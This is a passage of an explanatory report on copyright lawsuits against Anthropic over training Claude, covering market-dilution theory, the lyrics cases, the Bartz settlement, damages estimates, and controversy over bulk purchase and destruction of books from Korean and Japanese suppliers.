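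Chhabria nevertheless explained how a better-prepared plaintiff might succeed. A model trained on novels can help people produce huge numbers of novels very quickly. Even if the new books don't copy a sentence from the old ones, they can take sales by flooding the same market, which lawyers call market dilution. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument by comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria called that comparison "inapt" because schoolchildren could not produce competing books on such a scale.

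He expected the damage to vary. Writers of ordinary romance or spy novels might lose a lot of sales, while famous novelists with loyal readers might lose far fewer. He also set a demanding test, which asks how much worse the market would be if developers could copy the books than if they couldn't. A model trained only on old books and licensed text could still write competing novels, so only the harm beyond what that model would cause would count.

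The U.S. Copyright Office endorsed the dilution theory in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of *Generative AI Training*, the third part of its report on copyright and AI. The Office reasoned that the fourth fair-use factor refers to any effect on the potential market, which can include competition from works in the same style, but admitted that this was "uncharted territory". It also thought that lost licence fees should count where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, and that knowingly using pirated works should weigh against fair use without being decisive. Judges may find the report persuasive but do not have to follow it.

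Critics reply that copyright has never protected authors from competitors who do not copy them. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) makes this objection in its subtitle, "Competition Is Not Infringement". Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) quotes a brief in which Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A judge who accepted dilution against an AI company might have to accept it against a person who studied hundreds of thrillers and then wrote new ones unusually fast. The response to this is that AI writes faster and produces more than a person can, but neither Chhabria nor the Office said at what point competition becomes harm.

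#### The first appeals ruling on AI training

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, became the first appeals court to rule on fair use and AI training. It rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence for training a legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026).

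The decision does little to support the market dilution theory. The court treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing research platform, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Ross wanted lawyers to use its product, which found existing court opinions without writing anything new, instead of Westlaw.

The Westlaw case may help the publishers more with licence fees. The trial judge found harm to Westlaw's own market and to a potential market for training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026). The case also shows that a company can lose over training even if it didn't use a pirate library.

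Cognella is probably the plaintiff that could use the decision best, because it could argue that students ask Claude to explain a subject instead of buying a textbook. Anthropic would answer that Claude is a general product and that Ross built a direct rival to Westlaw. Judges in California do not have to follow the Third Circuit. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of both fair use and merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

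The next important ruling may come from New York, where OpenAI has asked for summary judgment and dilution is in dispute. According to Kang, 55 outside groups and individuals have filed briefs, not counting Authors Alliance. Until a court decides the point, Law360's *IP Notebook* is right to call the dilution theory unsettled.

#### Dilution and the scanned books

A scan kept in Anthropic's private library doesn't compete with anything on the market. So if a court follows Judge Alsup in assessing each copy separately, market dilution can make the training copies unlawful but not the scan.

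Chhabria took a different approach in *Kadrey*, judging Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training. If a judge applied that approach to Anthropic and found that dilution made the training unlawful, the judge could also find scanning books for that training unlawful. Anthropic would then have to rely on the argument that replacing a paper book with one digital file is fair use whatever the file is for.

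Proving the harm would also be difficult. Anthropic trained on only part of its scanned collection and has not published the titles. A publisher would have to show that its books were in that part and that Claude competes with them more strongly than it would have without the copied books.

### Lyrics and passages in Claude's answers

A publisher whose lyrics appear in Claude's answers can sue over those answers, even if Anthropic lawfully bought the songbook the lyrics came from. Alsup's ruling does not prevent this, because the *Bartz* authors did not complain about Claude's output. This is probably the most useful claim available to the owner of a scanned book.

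*Concord I* is the furthest along on this question. On 23 March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed 499 lyrics, both in training and in output, and that neither was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic filed its own motion in April.

PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) summarises Anthropic's defence. The company says users cause any lyrics to appear, because they type the requests. Courts have used similar reasoning to protect photocopier owners from liability for what customers copy. However, the publishers allege that Claude has memorised their lyrics, whereas a photocopier copies only what a customer brings. Anthropic also argues that the judge should consider training separately from output,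 and that the publishers have no evidence of market harm.

Anthropic claims that it had no particular need for lyrics. The publishers argue that if it did not need them, it had no justification for copying them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Anthropic responds that building a general-purpose model required essentially all publicly available web text, and that the lyrics were included as a byproduct, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026).

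That response would have to change to cover a printed songbook, which Anthropic had to buy, cut up and scan. The company could say that songbooks arrived by chance in bulk orders, but the publishers could point to the ambiguous internal memo that lists "music" as a category of book.

At a hearing on the motions on 21 October, Judge Lee appeared open to the idea that training on lyrics is fair use and said that AI-written "mash-up" lyrics might be fair too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another hearing on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Judges often test both sides at hearings, so neither remark reliably predicts her decision. But her trouble sorting the outputs suggests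 that she may treat exact lyrics differently from new songs that resemble them.

A claim over Claude's output needs examples of infringing answers, which may be getting harder to find. Since January 2025, a court-approved agreement in *Concord I* has required Anthropic to maintain safeguards against reproducing the publishers' lyrics. The publishers listed 20,517 songs in *Concord II*, but Anthropic objected that their complaint did not contain "even a single example" of an infringing answer, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026).

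### Missing copyright notices

The claim that Anthropic removed copyright notices became harder to win on 16 September 2026, when the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of similar claims in *Doe v. GitHub*, a case about an AI system that writes software. The trial judge had dismissed them because the programmers did not allege that the system produced identical copies of their code. Unlike the Third Circuit's ruling in the Ross case, the Ninth Circuit's ruling binds Judge Lee. Anthropic sent it to her the next day.

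In *Concord II*, Anthropic also argues that the law only forbids removing notices from a complete work, and that the publishers' works are whole compositions, with words and music. According to Music Business Worldwide, Anthropic says the publishers never allege that it possessed those compositions.

The argument may work for lyrics copied from a website, but it would be weaker for a scanned songbook, which contains the words, the score and usually a copyright notice. The publishers would still have to prove that Anthropic removed the notice with the required knowledge, and their best evidence is about web pages.

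### Pirated copies of the same titles

The plaintiffs' strongest claim is piracy, but it helps them least with the scanned books, because Alsup ruled on the pirated files and the scans separately.

The copyright owner of a book that Anthropic both pirated and scanned can therefore sue over the pirated file and ignore the scan. The copyright owner of Kirk Wallace Johnson's *The Fishermen and the Dragon* can't do this, because Anthropic scanned that book but did not pirate it.

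The music publishers have also had to change how they use the piracy allegations. They originally accused Anthropic of helping other people infringe. In early 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* that this kind of liability requires intent, not just knowledge of other people's infringement. The publishers responded by moving the claim in *Concord II* from the company to Dario Amodei and Ben Mann (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim*, 2026). The claim makes sense for torrenting, because strangers receive pieces of the files. It has no obvious use against the scanning, because nobody alleges that Anthropic passed the scans to anyone.

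### What the *Bartz* settlement covers

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the owners of 482,460 pirated works. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, noting that owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3 per cent. That is a very high rate for a class action.

The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they requested to about $101.6 million. After fees and other costs, about $1.38 billion remains, or $3,127 for each claimed work, according to a calculation by the author Courtney Milan that Writer Beware published. For most trade books still under contract, the author and publisher each receive half by default. An author who has recovered the rights receives the full amount. For educational books, the split depends on the contract.

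Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, and owners should receive about 70 per cent first and the rest later. Two law firms or groups of firms appealed in August over legal fees. A class member whose objections had failed filed a notice of appeal on 31 August, which could delay the payments.

The settlement covers only listed works from LibGen and PiLiMi, so the owner of a book that Anthropic only bought and scanned receives no payment and has not released any legal claims.

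If Anthropic both pirated and scanned a book, however, an owner who stayed in the settlement has probably given up any claim over the scanned copy as well. In return for about $3,000 per listed book, these owners gave up their claims over past "AI inputs", which the court described as "pirating and copying their works". That wording is broad enough to include scanning the same book and training on the scan.

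Owners kept three kinds of claim:

- **Output.** They can sue if Claude reproduces their work, including in the past.
- **Later conduct.** The release stops at 25 August 2025, so it does not cover training a new model on an old scan after that date.
- **Unlisted works.** The settlement leaves claims over any other book untouched, even if the same person owns both.

Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies of class members' books, but it may keep the scans. One class member objected, asking the court to stop the company from using scanned books for training. The judge overruled the objection because the request went beyond the settlement and its available remedies.

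### Why some owners opted out

Copyright owners who opted out of the settlement gave up a fairly certain payment for a chance at a much larger one. John Carreyrou and five other authors, who sued in December 2025, called the settlement's $3,000 per work "a tiny fraction (just 2%)" of the $150,000 maximum, according to Publishers Weekly. They want $150,000 per work from each of six AI companies, for a total of $900,000 per work.

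Their lawyers take 35 per cent of anything they win and pay the costs in the meantime. An author entitled to the whole $3,127 would need an award of about $4,800 from Anthropic to end up with the same amount, or about $9,600 if the author thinks the chance of winning is one in two. Both figures halve for an author who would have split the settlement with a publisher but would not have to split an award.

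An award of $10,000 is well within the legal range, so the decision was not reckless. But the court described the $750 minimum as the most common award in copyright cases, and a plaintiff who loses on fair use gets nothing.

Opting out also preserved any claim over a scanned copy of the same book. This probably persuaded few people to opt out, since Alsup had already ruled against such claims.

### What the claims could be worth

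The table applies three amounts to the plaintiffs' lists: the usual minimum, the approximate payment in *Bartz* and the maximum for wilful infringement.

| List of works | Number | At $750 each | At $3,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concord I* | 499 | $374,000 | $1.5 million | $74.9 million |
| *Concord II*, pirated books | 714 | $536,000 | $2.1 million | $107 million |
| *Concord II*, training or output | 20,517 | $15.4 million | $61.6 million | $3.08 billion |
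| BMG | 493 | $370,000 | $1.5 million | $74 million |
| Round Hill, sample only | 500 | $375,000 | $1.5 million | $75 million |
| Valid *Bartz* opt-outs | 1,802 | $1.4 million | $5.4 million | $270 million |

The publishers would therefore receive $3 billion only if they won on every song, proved that Anthropic infringed wilfully and were awarded the maximum each time. Without wilfulness the limit is $30,000 a work, or about $616 million for 20,517 songs. At the *Bartz* rate they would receive a fiftieth of the $3 billion. Round Hill Music says its damages could reach $1 billion, according to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music sues Anthropic* (2026), but that would require the maximum award on about 6,700 songs, and its list has 500.

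Anthropic may also dispute the number of works. The Copyright Act treats all parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages, so it could argue that a songbook of 50 songs qualifies for only one award. The Ninth Circuit asks whether each part has independent economic value, and publishers who license songs individually have a good argument that each song does.

Scanning that is fair use adds nothing to any of these totals, because fair use is not infringement under the Copyright Act. Even if a court ruled against the scanning, an owner who also won a claim over a pirated copy of the same book would receive only one award, because statutory damages are set per work. The scanning might affect how large an award the jury chose.

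The scanning would matter most for books that Anthropic bought and never pirated. The pirated LibGen and PiLiMi collections held at least seven million copies and yielded 482,460 eligible works, about 7 per cent. If the same proportion applied to two million scanned books, about 138,000 works would qualify. Claims over them would total $103 million at $750 per work and $414 million at $3,000.

This estimate is very rough. Popular second-hand books may be more likely to have timely US registrations, which would raise the total, but some of the books will also be on the *Bartz* list, which would lower it. Plaintiffs would struggle to get the wilful maximum, because Anthropic had paid for the books and a federal judge agreed that it could scan them.

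### Where the cases stand in December 2026

| Case | Latest reported step | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | Final approval on 20 July; appeals filed in August | Appeals and payments |
| *Concord I* | Hearings on 21 and 30 October | Both sides' motions for summary judgment |
| *Concord II* | Partial dismissal on 4 November, with permission to amend | Piracy and training claims; possible new complaint |
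| *Gilbert* | Anthropic's opposition on 10 September | Motion to dismiss part of the counterclaim |
| *Round Hill* | Complaint on 17 August | No reported ruling |
| *Sony* | Complaint on 28 August | No reported ruling |
| *Cognella* | Complaint on 4 May | No reported ruling |
| *Chicken Soup for the Soul* | Complaints in March and on 7 May | No reported ruling |

There are also no reported fair-use rulings in the suits by BMG, Carreyrou, Cruz, Kwon and the *Shakespeare* plaintiffs.

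***Concord I*** has lost some of its original claims. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), issued by Judge Lee in October, allowed the publishers to pursue Anthropic for its users' infringement and for removing copyright information. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026) withdrew the claims about users on 20 April 2026, after the Supreme Court decided *Cox*. "With prejudice" means the publishers cannot bring those claims again.

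Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that the case was paused under a 90-day stay when the publishers filed their amended complaint in May. They resumed arguing over summary judgment on 17 August. As of early December, the motions still appear to be pending.

The publishers filed ***Concord II*** because Judge Lee refused in October 2025 to let them add torrenting claims to the first case, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). The publishers say Anthropic opposed the addition by arguing that torrenting was unrelated to their existing claims. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers' Second Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic asked the court to pause the second case because it overlapped with the first. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since the second case also covers training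 and output. It is unclear what became of Anthropic's request, but the case was moving by August.

By then, the publishers had filed a second amended complaint in this case too. It may be the July filing that Drecksler described, which would explain why the July date did not fit *Concord I*.

On 3 August Anthropic and Amodei asked Judge Lee to dismiss parts of the new complaint. According to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026), Anthropic challenged the claims about Claude's output and copyright information. Amodei challenged the claim that he had infringed directly by torrenting, saying the publishers had not alleged that he copied anything himself. The publishers replied that a chief executive who orders the copying is directly liable, and called the motions "thin challenges", according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To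 Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*.

Lee ruled for Anthropic and Amodei on 4 November but allowed the publishers to try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Law360 says the dismissed claims covered more than 20,000 songs, but the ruling probably did not end the $3 billion case, because neither motion challenged the claims that Anthropic torrented songbooks and copied songs to train Claude. The training claim involves the same 20,517 songs, and the publishers' allegation about scanned songbooks belongs to that part of the case. That allegation probably survived, in which case no judge has yet ruled on it.

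### Anthropic's counterclaim against Gilbert

Daniel Gilbert sued Anthropic without a lawyer over a pirated copy of *Hacking World of Warcraft*. On 19 August Anthropic answered with a counterclaim asking the Massachusetts court to declare that the company did not infringe his copyright.

According to Anthropic's account, as summarised by PayAuthors, the company used books from LibGen and PiLiMi in research training runs from 2021 until late 2022. In October 2022 it stopped a run, removed those books and started again, at a cost of about $5 million, and the resulting model became Claude 1. Anthropic says it still uses text from LibGen in a filter that blocks Claude from repeating existing writing. No court has tested these statements.

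Anthropic also says that it later bought a printed copy of Gilbert's book in a bulk purchase. That admission sets him apart from most of the newer plaintiffs, who can only guess whether Anthropic bought their books. His complaint concerns the pirated file, so the court may never consider the scan. If it does, a judge outside California could consider the purchase and scanning of an identified book without being bound by Alsup or the Ninth Circuit.

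The counterclaim reopens an argument that Anthropic lost in *Bartz*. The company calls Alsup's view that it kept a general-purpose library "erroneous" and says it bought the printed copy for training. If the Massachusetts judge agrees that training was the purpose throughout, Anthropic could defend the pirated file as a step towards a transformative use, a defence Alsup did not allow. The same argument would make the legality of the scanned copy depend more on whether training is fair use than it does under Alsup's ruling.

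A counterclaim can also continue after the plaintiff drops the suit, so Gilbert may not be able to end the dispute that way. On 27 August he asked the court to dismiss part of the counterclaim, and Anthropic opposed the request on 10 September.

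## Objections from booksellers, libraries and Japanese publishers

The lawsuits concern copying, but much of the public anger in 2026 was about the separate matter of destroying the books. Pulping a scarce first edition of a Victorian novel would be a loss, even though the copyright has expired and scanning it infringes nothing. Scanning a recent bestseller does copy a protected work, but many other copies would remain after one paperback was destroyed.

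US copyright law gives people who object to the destruction almost no way to stop it. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 lets artists prevent the destruction of some paintings and sculptures, but its definition of a work of visual art excludes books. Objectors therefore have to persuade the company not to pulp books it owns, or persuade booksellers not to supply it.

### Bulk orders from Korea and elsewhere

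Large orders from AI companies are hard to identify because the companies can buy through dealers, but the Korean orders are unusually well documented. A South Korean wholesaler, Woongjin Booxen, shipped about 80 tonnes of new Korean-language books to the United States for Anthropic, according to JoongAng Ilbo's *AI企業が「図書ハンティング」…韓国語の書籍80トンがアンソロピックに渡る（1）*, published on 17 October 2026. The newspaper counted five purchases since 2025, totalling about 200,000 books. The books went from Busan to Long Beach, Los Angeles and Tacoma.

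The newspaper relied on two services that compile shipping records, ImportKey and Panjiva. The buyer was Better World Books, the second-hand bookseller already named as one of Anthropic's suppliers. JoongAng Ilbo reports that Anthropic had hired the company to obtain and deliver books. The shipping data is therefore evidence of a sale to Better World Books, but the link to Anthropic depends on that contract.

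If the report is right, Anthropic was still buying Korean books in about June 2026, a year after Judge Alsup's ruling. That is better evidence of continued buying than the 2024 plan Sony and Warner Chappell cite.

The newspaper compares the 200,000 books with three years of new titles in South Korea. Anthropic could have obtained nearly everything published there in that time if it bought one copy of each title, but far fewer titles if it bought several copies of popular books. The books were new and came from a wholesaler, so they are poor evidence that Anthropic destroyed anything rare.

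In 2026, American booksellers also raised suspicions about bulk orders from a company called Zoom Books, and the news site 404 Media tracked a shipment of rare books. An unusual order or a delivery address would not be enough to attribute the orders or the shipment to Anthropic, because dealers buy in bulk to resell and a scanning contractor may have many clients. A contract, a payment record or an admission would be much stronger evidence.

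### What Nippan sold

Nippan, a major Japanese wholesaler that supplies shops with books from many publishers, has reportedly admitted the sales. Anthropic's internal documents from *Bartz* list "Nippan Japan" among distributors in Europe, the United States and Asia, according to *Japanese publishers reportedly outraged after domestic company admits to selling large volumes* (Amber V, 2026), an English summary of a report in the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun.

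The Japan Book Publishers Association wrote to Nippan's parent company, Nippan Group Holdings, on 17 September 2026 to ask whether Anthropic had bought its members' books, and what Nippan thought about selling large quantities overseas without the publishers' permission. Nippan replied that one of its companies had sold books to Anthropic for about a year from December 2024, but had not known they were for AI training. An unnamed industry source described the reply to the news agency Kyodo, and Japan Today published Kyodo's report as *Japan book wholesaler admits selling books to Anthropic*.

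Nippan supported the source's account when, by 7 October, one of its subsidiaries opened an enquiry desk for publishers. The trade paper The Bunka News treated this as, in effect, an admission (Nariai, *【続報】日販GHD アンソロピックへの書籍大量販売認める 出版社個別照会を受け付け*, 2026). The subsidiary is probably Nippan IPS, which exports Japanese books, since the paper lists it among the article's subjects.

#### What Nippan knew

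Nippan's claim that it did not know what the books were for is easier to believe for the first sales than for the last. In December 2024 Anthropic was keeping the programme quiet, and it had told other distributors that it wanted books for a "research library". But in June 2025 Alsup described the buying, scanning and training in a public ruling, and newspapers around the world covered it. Nippan kept selling for about six more months. Its staff may have missed the news, or the people who handled the orders may never have asked why an AI company wanted so many books.

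Even if Nippan knew, the sales were probably lawful, because Article 26-2 of Japan's Copyright Act contains a version of the first-sale doctrine. The publishers' complaint is mostly about trust. An executive quoted by Yomiuri said Nippan was supposed to protect Japan's publishing culture, and added, "I cannot forgive it for doing something that could undermine that very culture."

Nippan's parent company seems to have accepted that it had a problem of this kind. In October it set up a "transaction ethics review committee" that reports directly to the holding company (Nariai, 2026, *【続報】日販GHD 取引倫理審査委員会を設置 アンソロピックへの書籍大量販売問題受け*). Such a committee could turn down a sale that the law allows.

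#### The list and the out-of-print books

Early reports gave no reliable figure for the number of books. By late November Yomiuri put the number at tens of thousands, according to *380-publisher Japanese group presses Nippan over out-of-print books sold to Anthropic* (2026) from Entangled Text, a news page run by a writing-software company. That would be less than 5 per cent of the two million books that Anthropic's American programme may have processed.

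Entangled Text reports Nippan as saying that Anthropic supplied a list of books and that Nippan shipped everything on it. In the United States, Anthropic seems to have bought many of its books in bulk from second-hand dealers, with chance deciding many of the titles. But if Anthropic asked Nippan for particular books, as Nippan says, it would be difficult for the company to argue that a Japanese title had reached its scanners by accident.

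Publishers then found that the books included many out-of-print and out-of-stock titles. HON.jp News Blog's daily summary of publishing news, *日販がAnthropicに売った本の中に「絶版」や「品切れ」が含まれていたなど 日刊出版ニュースまとめ 2026.11.27* (2026), led with the discovery. Publishers may reprint out-of-stock books, but they have stopped publishing out-of-print ones, and the rights to those may have gone back to their authors.

On 24 November the association asked Nippan to confirm with Anthropic whether it had used the books for AI training. It also asked for an enquiry desk for authors. Authors would need one, because a publisher that has given up a book has little reason to ask about it on the author's behalf.

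Nippan can pass on the question about training but can't answer it. Anthropic would have to check its data mixes.

### Japanese law and where the scanning happened

The publishers say that anyone supplying books for AI training needs permission from authors and publishers. Japanese copyright law is less demanding. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, lets anyone use a work without permission when the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it. Reading a novel for pleasure or instruction counts as enjoyment. The article lists data analysis as one permitted use and defines it broadly enough to include AI training.

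The article has two limits:

- **Necessity.** The use must not go beyond what the purpose requires.
- **Unreasonable harm.** The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and the way it is used.

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy, discussed the second limit in guidance published in 2024. The test is whether the use competes with the work in its market or blocks a future way of selling it. The agency's standard example is a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Someone who copies it to train a model is taking what the owner sells.

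An ordinary novel is different because its publisher sells it for people to read. Publishers could argue that they now also sell licences for AI training, so unlicensed scanning takes that market from them. This argument gets stronger as such sales become more common, but it is circular in the same way as in the United States. The agency's guidance does not bind judges, either.

#### A different reason for allowing a scan

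Alsup approved the scans as replacements for books Anthropic had purchased. Under Article 30-4, a Japanese court would have to give great weight to the purpose of Anthropic's library and much less to the purchase and destruction of the books.

A company would therefore have a good defence in Japan for a scan made only for training, but a scan that Anthropic kept forever in a library where employees could read the books would be harder to defend. The copyright owner could argue that Anthropic was partly collecting books to read, or that keeping everything went beyond what training required.

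In Japan, the defence that scanning only replaces a paper copy with a file would not help much. The country has no general fair-use defence, and its private-copying exception covers individuals and households. In 2014 the Intellectual Property High Court ruled against a company that scanned customers' own books for them, usually after cutting off the spines. The exception did not apply because the company made the copies, even though the customers owned the books. Article 30-4 would not clearly have protected the company either, because the scans were for reading.

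#### Which country's law applies

Copyright is territorial, which means courts generally judge an act of copying by the law of the place where it happened. A Japanese novel scanned in Illinois is therefore a matter for US law, not Japanese law. If Anthropic made later copies in another country, those may need to be judged separately under that country's law.

No one has reported where the Nippan books were scanned. Datamation, Anthropic's probable contractor, is in Illinois, and the Korean books went to ports on the US west coast, so the Japanese books probably went to the United States too. If they did, Article 30-4 does not protect Anthropic, and the publishers face a fair use defense.

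A publisher that owns the copyright in a Japanese book can sue in the United States without registering the copyright there, but it generally needs a timely US registration to claim statutory damages. Without one, it would have to prove its actual loss or Anthropic's profits from the infringement. For a single out-of-print book, either amount might be too small to cover a lawyer's fees. The registration requirement probably also kept most Japanese books out of the *Bartz* settlement.

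### Did Anthropic destroy rare books?

The ten titles identified in the American lawsuits give little cause for alarm. The nine books in *Bartz* and Daniel Gilbert's *Hacking World of Warcraft* are all fairly recent and commercially published. Large second-hand dealers also stock mostly common books. But the sample is tiny, and these titles came to light because their authors sued, which the author of a forgotten pamphlet from 1920 is in no position to do.

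The Japanese books are a better reason for concern, because Anthropic apparently asked for them by title and many were no longer available new. But many copies of a book can survive after its publisher stops printing it. A novel that sold 200,000 copies can be out of print and still be common in Tokyo's second-hand shops. A wholesaler's copy is also unlikely to have anything that makes it unique, such as a famous owner's notes.

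The claim that Anthropic destroyed the last surviving copies of some books is much harder to support. Japanese publishers have had to deposit their books with the National Diet Library since 1948, and many other countries have similar rules. A book held in a national library is not lost when a company pulps another copy. Deposit is never complete, particularly for pamphlets and privately printed books, so Anthropic could have destroyed a last copy without knowing it, but nobody has shown this for any named title.

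A full list of the scanned books would settle much of the argument. Librarians could compare it with their shared catalogues and find the titles that few or no libraries hold. Anthropic has a catalogue of its scans, so it should be able to produce the list without difficulty, but copyright owners could also use the list to sue.

Publishers adopted ISBNs only from about 1970, so a list organised by ISBN would be least useful for the older books that are most likely to be rare. It would also describe editions, so it wouldn't show whether a particular copy had been signed or specially bound. The page images might show handwritten notes, but the only covers Anthropic is known to have scanned are those of paperbacks.

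An answer could come sooner in Japan than in the United States, because Nippan worked from a list and each publisher can ask the enquiry desk about its own titles. If the association collected the answers, it could check the scarcest titles against library holdings without Anthropic's help.

### Books that are pulped anyway

Publishers, shops and libraries routinely destroy books. American shops often tear the covers off unsold mass-market paperbacks, send the covers back for credit and discard the rest. In 2003 BBC News reported that builders had mixed about 2.5 million pulped Mills & Boon romances into the surface of the M6 Toll, an English motorway. That may be more books than Project Panama planned to scan in six months.

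Americans buy more than 750 million printed books a year, according to the sales tracker Circana BookScan, so two million books is less than 0.3 per cent of one year's sales. In Japan, more than half of magazines now go back unsold, HON.jp News Blog reported in November, and returned magazines are usually pulped.

These comparisons are a fair answer to people who are shocked by the total, but they address the worry about rare books less well. Publishers pulp thousands of copies of the same title, so even a million surplus romances can be used in building a road without any text being lost. Anthropic wanted as many different titles as possible, and pulping one copy of a rare enough book could lose its text for good.

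Press coverage has tended to treat the two as the same. Tom's Guide's *Millions of books are reportedly being destroyed to train AI*, published on 4 August 2026, called the "dismantling of classic literature" disheartening. Classics are least at risk because so many copies exist.

Anthropic gave Tom's Guide a response for the article. Its court defence addresses the infringement claim, but would not reassure people worried about scarce books, who would want to know whether anyone checked for such books before the cutting began.

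Two days later the Copyright Alliance joined the criticism. Its chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid (2026), began *AI Developers' Trail of Book Destruction* by stating the group's support for "responsible, ethical, and respectful" AI. An ethical standard is a sensible choice, since destroying the books breaks no copyright rule. But the group's members have a financial interest in the copying, not the destruction, so the destruction helps their case mainly by making people angry.

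Two readers who commented on the Japan Today article saw little to regret. One thought it better for a book to be read by "something" than to sit on a shelf. The other said that an author with hardly any readers should be happy to help train an AI model on Japanese culture. These are reasons for using the text but not for destroying the books, since a scarce book can be copied with a camera and a cradle without harming it.

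Librarians had a version of this argument long before AI. During the twentieth century, American libraries microfilmed newspapers and fragile books, often cut the bindings to do it, and threw many of the originals away. The novelist Nicholson Baker attacked the libraries in *Double Fold* (2001), saying the film was often poor and the paper would have lasted much longer than they claimed. Richard Cox, who taught archivists, replied in *Vandals in the Stacks?* (2002) that no library can keep everything and somebody has to choose.

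Cox's reply works for Anthropic when the books are common. But the libraries made their film for the public, whereas only Anthropic can use its scans. The company can't open the whole collection to the public, because Alsup approved the scanning partly because the files stayed private. It could share scans of books whose copyright has expired, and if it did destroy a rare one, sharing the scan would at least give readers back the text.
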